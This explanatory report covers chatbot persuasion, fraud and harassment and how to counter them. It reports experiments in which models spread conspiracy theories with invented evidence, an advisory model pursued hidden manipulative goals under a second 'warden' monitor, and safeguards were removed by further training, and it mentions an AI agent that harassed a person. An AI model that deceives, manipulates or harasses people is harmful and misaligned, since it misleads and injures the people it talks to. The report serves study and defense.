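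People also increasingly start the conversation themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. In every 100 million conversations, that would be 510,000 about elections or voting and 10,000 requests for advice on how to vote. Someone who asks is already paying attention, which removes the step where persuasion is most likely to fail. But Velez and colleagues note that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

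Parties are already looking at what chatbots tell these people. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study in which chatbots presented the Republican economic message more coherently than the Democratic one. The study suggests that models reproduce a party's argument better when the party repeats it consistently in public. A party might therefore reach voters through a chatbot it doesn't control, but the study didn't measure whether the chatbots' answers changed anyone's vote.

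### When a few people are enough

An average shift is the wrong measure for fraud. Suppose a criminal messages a million people, 1.7% reply, and 1% of those who reply send $2,000 each. The criminal takes $340,000 from 170 victims, but the average loss is 34 cents per person contacted, which is too small for any national survey to detect.

The other parts of the chain also protect people less from fraud than from political persuasion. A change in political opinion has to last until polling day to affect a vote, but a victim who recognises the fraud the next morning has already sent the money. Rival fraudsters also don't cancel each other out, as rival campaigns might. The main opposition comes from the victim's bank, if it stops the payment in time.

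The chain hardly applies to harassment, because the harasser has chosen one target, who can be frightened without replying, believing anything or staying in the conversation. A chatbot that could barely change an election result might still ruin someone's life, so in both cases an assessor should estimate how many people would suffer serious harm and how severe it would be.

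## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

A safeguard can change what a model will say, put the user on guard, or stop a message or payment from getting through. Researchers can test many safeguards the way they test persuasion, by giving them to some participants at random and comparing the results:

reduction in harm = 1 − (harmful effect with the safeguard ÷ harmful effect without it)

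They also need to measure how a safeguard affects honest conversations. A safeguard that made people ignore everything a chatbot told them would prevent manipulation, but it would also stop them from taking good advice.

### Telling the model to stay accurate

The simplest safeguard against false claims is an instruction not to make them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction in a series of four experiments. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, as assigned at random, and participants rated their belief again. There was no neutral conversation for comparison because earlier experiments had found that such a conversation barely changed belief.

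The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall when it argued against (points) | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed by further training | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

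The standard model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations, as readily as the model without safeguards, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference here. Instructing the model to be accurate cut the rise in belief by about 60% and did not reliably weaken its arguments against conspiracy theories.

Part of the improvement came from the model not following instructions. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to support the theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. On these figures, weaker arguments account for about four of the seven points lost, and noncompliance for about three.

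The instruction doesn't prevent a chatbot from misleading people with true facts, as the charity did when it reported how many wells it had but not how many were dry. With the instruction in place, belief still rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. An operator who wants to deceive people will also leave the instruction out, so the developer has to build the same restraint into the model.

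The fourth experiment suggests that a developer can do this. Costello and colleagues told four newer models that they could invent evidence, and left the companies' safeguards in place:

| Model told to argue for the theory | Share of conversations in which it did | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
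| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. It still complied in about a fifth of them, so a determined operator could keep trying. All four companies have since released newer models, which an assessor would have to test separately.

Correction also worked. After the misleading conversations, another chatbot told participants that the first had deceived them and rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the misleading conversations. But the researchers corrected participants immediately and had a record of each conversation. Someone misled at home may never get a correction and has little reason to look for one, because people trusted AI more after the misleading conversations than before.

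People were also less willing to spread the theory than the changes in belief suggest. In the fourth experiment, none of the models reliably increased the share of people willing to post in support of the theory, while arguing against it cut that share by 23.9 percentage points. These were mock posts, so nobody published anything.

### A second AI that watches the conversation

An adviser can steer someone towards a bad decision without making a false claim. In an experiment from May 2026, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a "warden", a second model that watches for this and warns the user:

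1. The participant reads about a decision, such as which candidate to hire, which fund to invest in or which files a coding agent may open.
2. An AI adviser discusses the decision with them. In two of each person's four decisions, it has a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee. In the other two, it is honest.
3. For some participants, chosen at random, the warden reads the conversation after each of the adviser's messages. It either sends the participant private advice or stays silent, and it can't block anything.
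4. The participant decides.

The 120 participants made the decision that matched the adviser's hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, a drop of 35 percentage points. The drop was smallest for hiring decisions, at 19 points, which could have been due to chance.

The warden also made people more suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, it too often classified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths as manipulation. Some of the harm was mild, though, because people who refused an honest coding agent access to a folder usually offered it the specific files it needed.

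Whether a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. If a manipulated decision and a spoiled honest one do equal harm, the warden breaks even when this share of conversations is manipulative:

8.6 ÷ (35.0 + 8.6) ≈ 20%

If a manipulated decision does ten times as much harm, the break-even share falls to about 2.4% (8.6 ÷ 358.6). A warden therefore makes more sense for a conversation with an unknown investment adviser than for one about recipes.

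A warden doesn't have to be as capable as the model it monitors. The warden in this experiment was an older, weaker model than the adviser. In simulations where AI models played the users, weak wardens cut the adviser's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and the strongest cut it to 10.8%. However, Wachowiak and colleagues found that the simulated users predicted real people's decisions poorly.

They also don't yet know whether people responded to the advice itself or merely to being warned. A dishonest operator has no reason to install a warden, so the warden would have to run on the user's phone or browser, where it would read private conversations. A model that ran entirely on the device would reduce this privacy risk.

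### Labels and warnings

A label that says "this is AI" is meant to prevent deception about who is speaking. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* describes a test of whether it also reduces persuasion. The researchers had 1,500 UK adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot about a policy and varied only what the survey page told them:

| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (points) |
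|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label alone made no meaningful difference, probably because almost everyone knew they had talked to an AI (at least 98% in every group). *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for written messages, in an experiment with 1,601 Americans. A label could even make a chatbot more persuasive, since people seem to argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI.

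Labels can still be useful despite these results. In the simulated romance scam, the volunteers believed both their partners were human, so they would have learned something important from a label, although a fraudster won't add one.

Revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions halved its effect. It also made people judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties for it, so few campaigns would reveal this information voluntarily. An operator could also lie about the aim, so the researchers want such disclosures to be legally binding and auditable.

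People can be given a general warning about chatbot persuasion without the operator's cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present one side of an issue. They report that this warning cut persuasion by 48.1% without significantly reducing trust in AI generally. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no detectable additional effect.

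The 48.1% reduction may be optimistic. Orchinik and Rand also calculated the reduction in points, as 2.1, which is about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change in opinion in the groups without a warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently, so neither is wrong, but an assessor shouldn't assume that a warning will halve the effect on a new topic.

Participants also saw the warning just before they talked to the chatbot, and it could become less effective if people saw it every day. In the earlier experiment on conspiracy believers, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds didn't clearly make it less persuasive. That is useful when the AI is right, but a warning may also do little to protect people when the AI is wrong.

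Practice might protect people for longer than a warning. "Inoculation" exposes people to weakened examples of a manipulative technique so they recognise it later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes teaching people about AI this way. The paper cites an analysis of many earlier studies, which found that inoculation builds resistance to persuasion, and a field experiment that showed 90-second videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users. Neither tested resistance to a chatbot, which can switch to another technique when the first one fails.

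### Developers' own frameworks

The leading companies publish frameworks that say which severe dangers they look for in a new model and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI's framework originally covered persuasion. In April 2025, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it, on the grounds that persuasion didn't meet the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would instead rely on the Model Spec, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

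In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. The old framework's most serious level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argued that this didn't excuse OpenAI. He also reported that OpenAI's o3 model evaluated the company's reasoning and recommended restoring persuasion, at least as a research category. Fortune (2025) reports that experts were split over the new framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories.

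Regulation has since brought the subject back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the EU code of practice and a California law, covers harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. But it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no capability levels for it. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing beforehand.

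Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction and added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a threshold at which a model could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm. Google will release a model that reaches this threshold only if an internal review finds the remaining risk acceptable. Reviewers can consider whether another company's public model is equally capable but has weaker safeguards, so one company's weak safeguards could lower the standard for others.

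Google also calls its threshold exploratory, but it tests for manipulation in experiments with people. Google DeepMind (2026) describes randomly assigning participants to a chatbot told to steer them, a chatbot without that explicit instruction, or no AI. The experiments measure how often a model tries to manipulate participants and how often it succeeds.

Anthropic's framework for meeting legal requirements, published in December 2025, covers manipulation, but its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that a version without safeguards scored in the range for the company's second tier of manipulation risk when it ran a simulated influence campaign. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have become too easy and its targets were simulated.

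These frameworks concern harm on a very large scale. OpenAI gives the example of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The harm from a chatbot that cheated one widow out of her savings, or sent strangers to one woman's house, would fall far below that. An assessor concerned with individual victims should look instead at the company's usage policy, how it handles complaints, and the refusal tests for harassment, repeated in every language the product supports.

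### Laws and their dates

| Rule | Applies since | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Bans certain kinds of harmful manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must inform people that they are AI, unless this is obvious |
| US ruling on AI voices in calls | February 2024 | Callers generally need prior consent to use an AI voice |
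| California bot law | July 2019 | Bans hiding that a bot is a bot in order to deceive people into a purchase or influence their vote |
| California companion chatbot law | January 2026 | Requires disclosure, a protocol for suicidal users and extra protection for children |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans two practices relevant to chatbots: using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour, and exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

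In the charity example, the invented donor is a deceptive technique, but losing a small donation may not count as significant harm. The second ban might cover exploiting the woman's debts, since they are part of her economic situation. Grief isn't on the list, so probably only the first ban could cover a chatbot that exploited it.

Article 50 requires the kind of label that made no difference to persuasion in the experiment above. The EU's separate rules on political advertising go further by requiring advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they used personal data for targeting. These rules don't currently govern persuasive chatbots, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* suggests them as a model.

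The EU code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet some of their duties under the AI Act. Following the *Code of Practice* (2025) isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models and treats harmful manipulation as one of the risks their developers must assess. The AI Act duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring older ones into line, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

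In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on artificial voices in phone calls also covers AI voices. The ruling doesn't apply to chatbots that text voters. The agency later fined the consultant behind the fake Biden calls $6 million, and the phone company that carried them agreed to pay $1 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant of criminal charges in 2025. That year the Supreme Court also held that federal trial courts don't have to follow the agency's reading of the 1991 law, so a court could still reject the 2024 ruling.

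California's companion chatbot law covers products that offer an ongoing, humanlike relationship. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it is AI. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows to be children to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. The law exempts ordinary customer service chatbots and doesn't ban persuasion.

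### Help for someone being harassed

A victim can report the harassment to the platform that carried the messages, the company behind the AI, and the police. The platform is often the best place to start, because the victim may not know which model wrote the messages, or whether an AI wrote them. To show that the conduct was repeated, it helps to have full copies of the messages, with dates and account names, and a record of any request to stop.

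The platform can remove the messages and ban the account. An AI company can also ban a user, as Anthropic did with the criminal who used Claude to write ransom notes, or alert the police, as OpenAI did in the Florida case. But a banned user can open another account or switch to a different model. Since May 2026, US platforms have had to provide a process for removing intimate images, including AI-made ones, and act within 48 hours of a valid request. That duty doesn't cover threatening text.

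Tracing the owner of an AI agent usually starts with the accounts it used. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh published a blog post and proposed a change to a software project. The services it used may hold an email address, a payment record or an internet address for the person who signed up. They won't normally give this information to a victim who asks. In the US, a victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the service to identify them. English courts can make similar orders. An owner who used false details and hid their internet address may still be impossible to find.

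Once the victim knows who is responsible, a court can order that person to stop. In England and Wales, breaking such an order without a reasonable excuse is a crime under the Protection from Harassment Act. The order binds only the person, so it should also cover messages they send through an AI agent. Evidence that bans and court orders work comes from individual cases, and nobody has run a controlled comparison of how often AI-assisted harassment stops after either one.

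### Open models and control over access to people

The main objection to safeguards in the model is that people can remove them. Google acknowledges in its framework that releasing a model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) may allow this. Costello and colleagues removed GPT-4o's safeguards with further training, even though its weights aren't public. Small open models can also become as persuasive as older leading ones, so a criminal doesn't need a company's permission to use a persuasive chatbot.

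A criminal still has to reach people and, in a fraud, get paid. Platforms can close fake accounts, phone networks can block calls, and banks can delay or refuse payments, whichever model the criminal used. Google similarly cites the "viability of social defenses" as a reason not to require costlier security for highly manipulative models.

In the fraud example from the previous section, a million messages led to 170 victims. If platforms and phone networks blocked 80% of the messages, 34 people would still try to send money, and if banks stopped half of those payments, 17 would lose it. The criminal could make up for the blocked messages by sending five times as many, because each one costs almost nothing. A stopped payment is harder to make up for, because the criminal has already done the work of winning the victim's trust.

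Harassment is harder to stop this way. The harasser needs no payment and may send only a few messages from accounts that look normal. Controls on bulk messaging would miss these messages, so the victim has to rely on blocking, reporting and the courts.

Outside control over access also does little when the persuader owns the channel, as a company with a popular chatbot does. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* is somewhat reassuring, because the hidden arguments it tested had little effect. Velez and colleagues conclude that to have a meaningful effect, a company would have to persuade openly, which regulators could police more easily and customers might resent. But a regulator can't reliably detect hidden or open persuasion from the company's public statements. The regulator would need access to the chatbot's hidden instructions, details of its post-training,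 and a way to run its own test conversations on the version the public uses.
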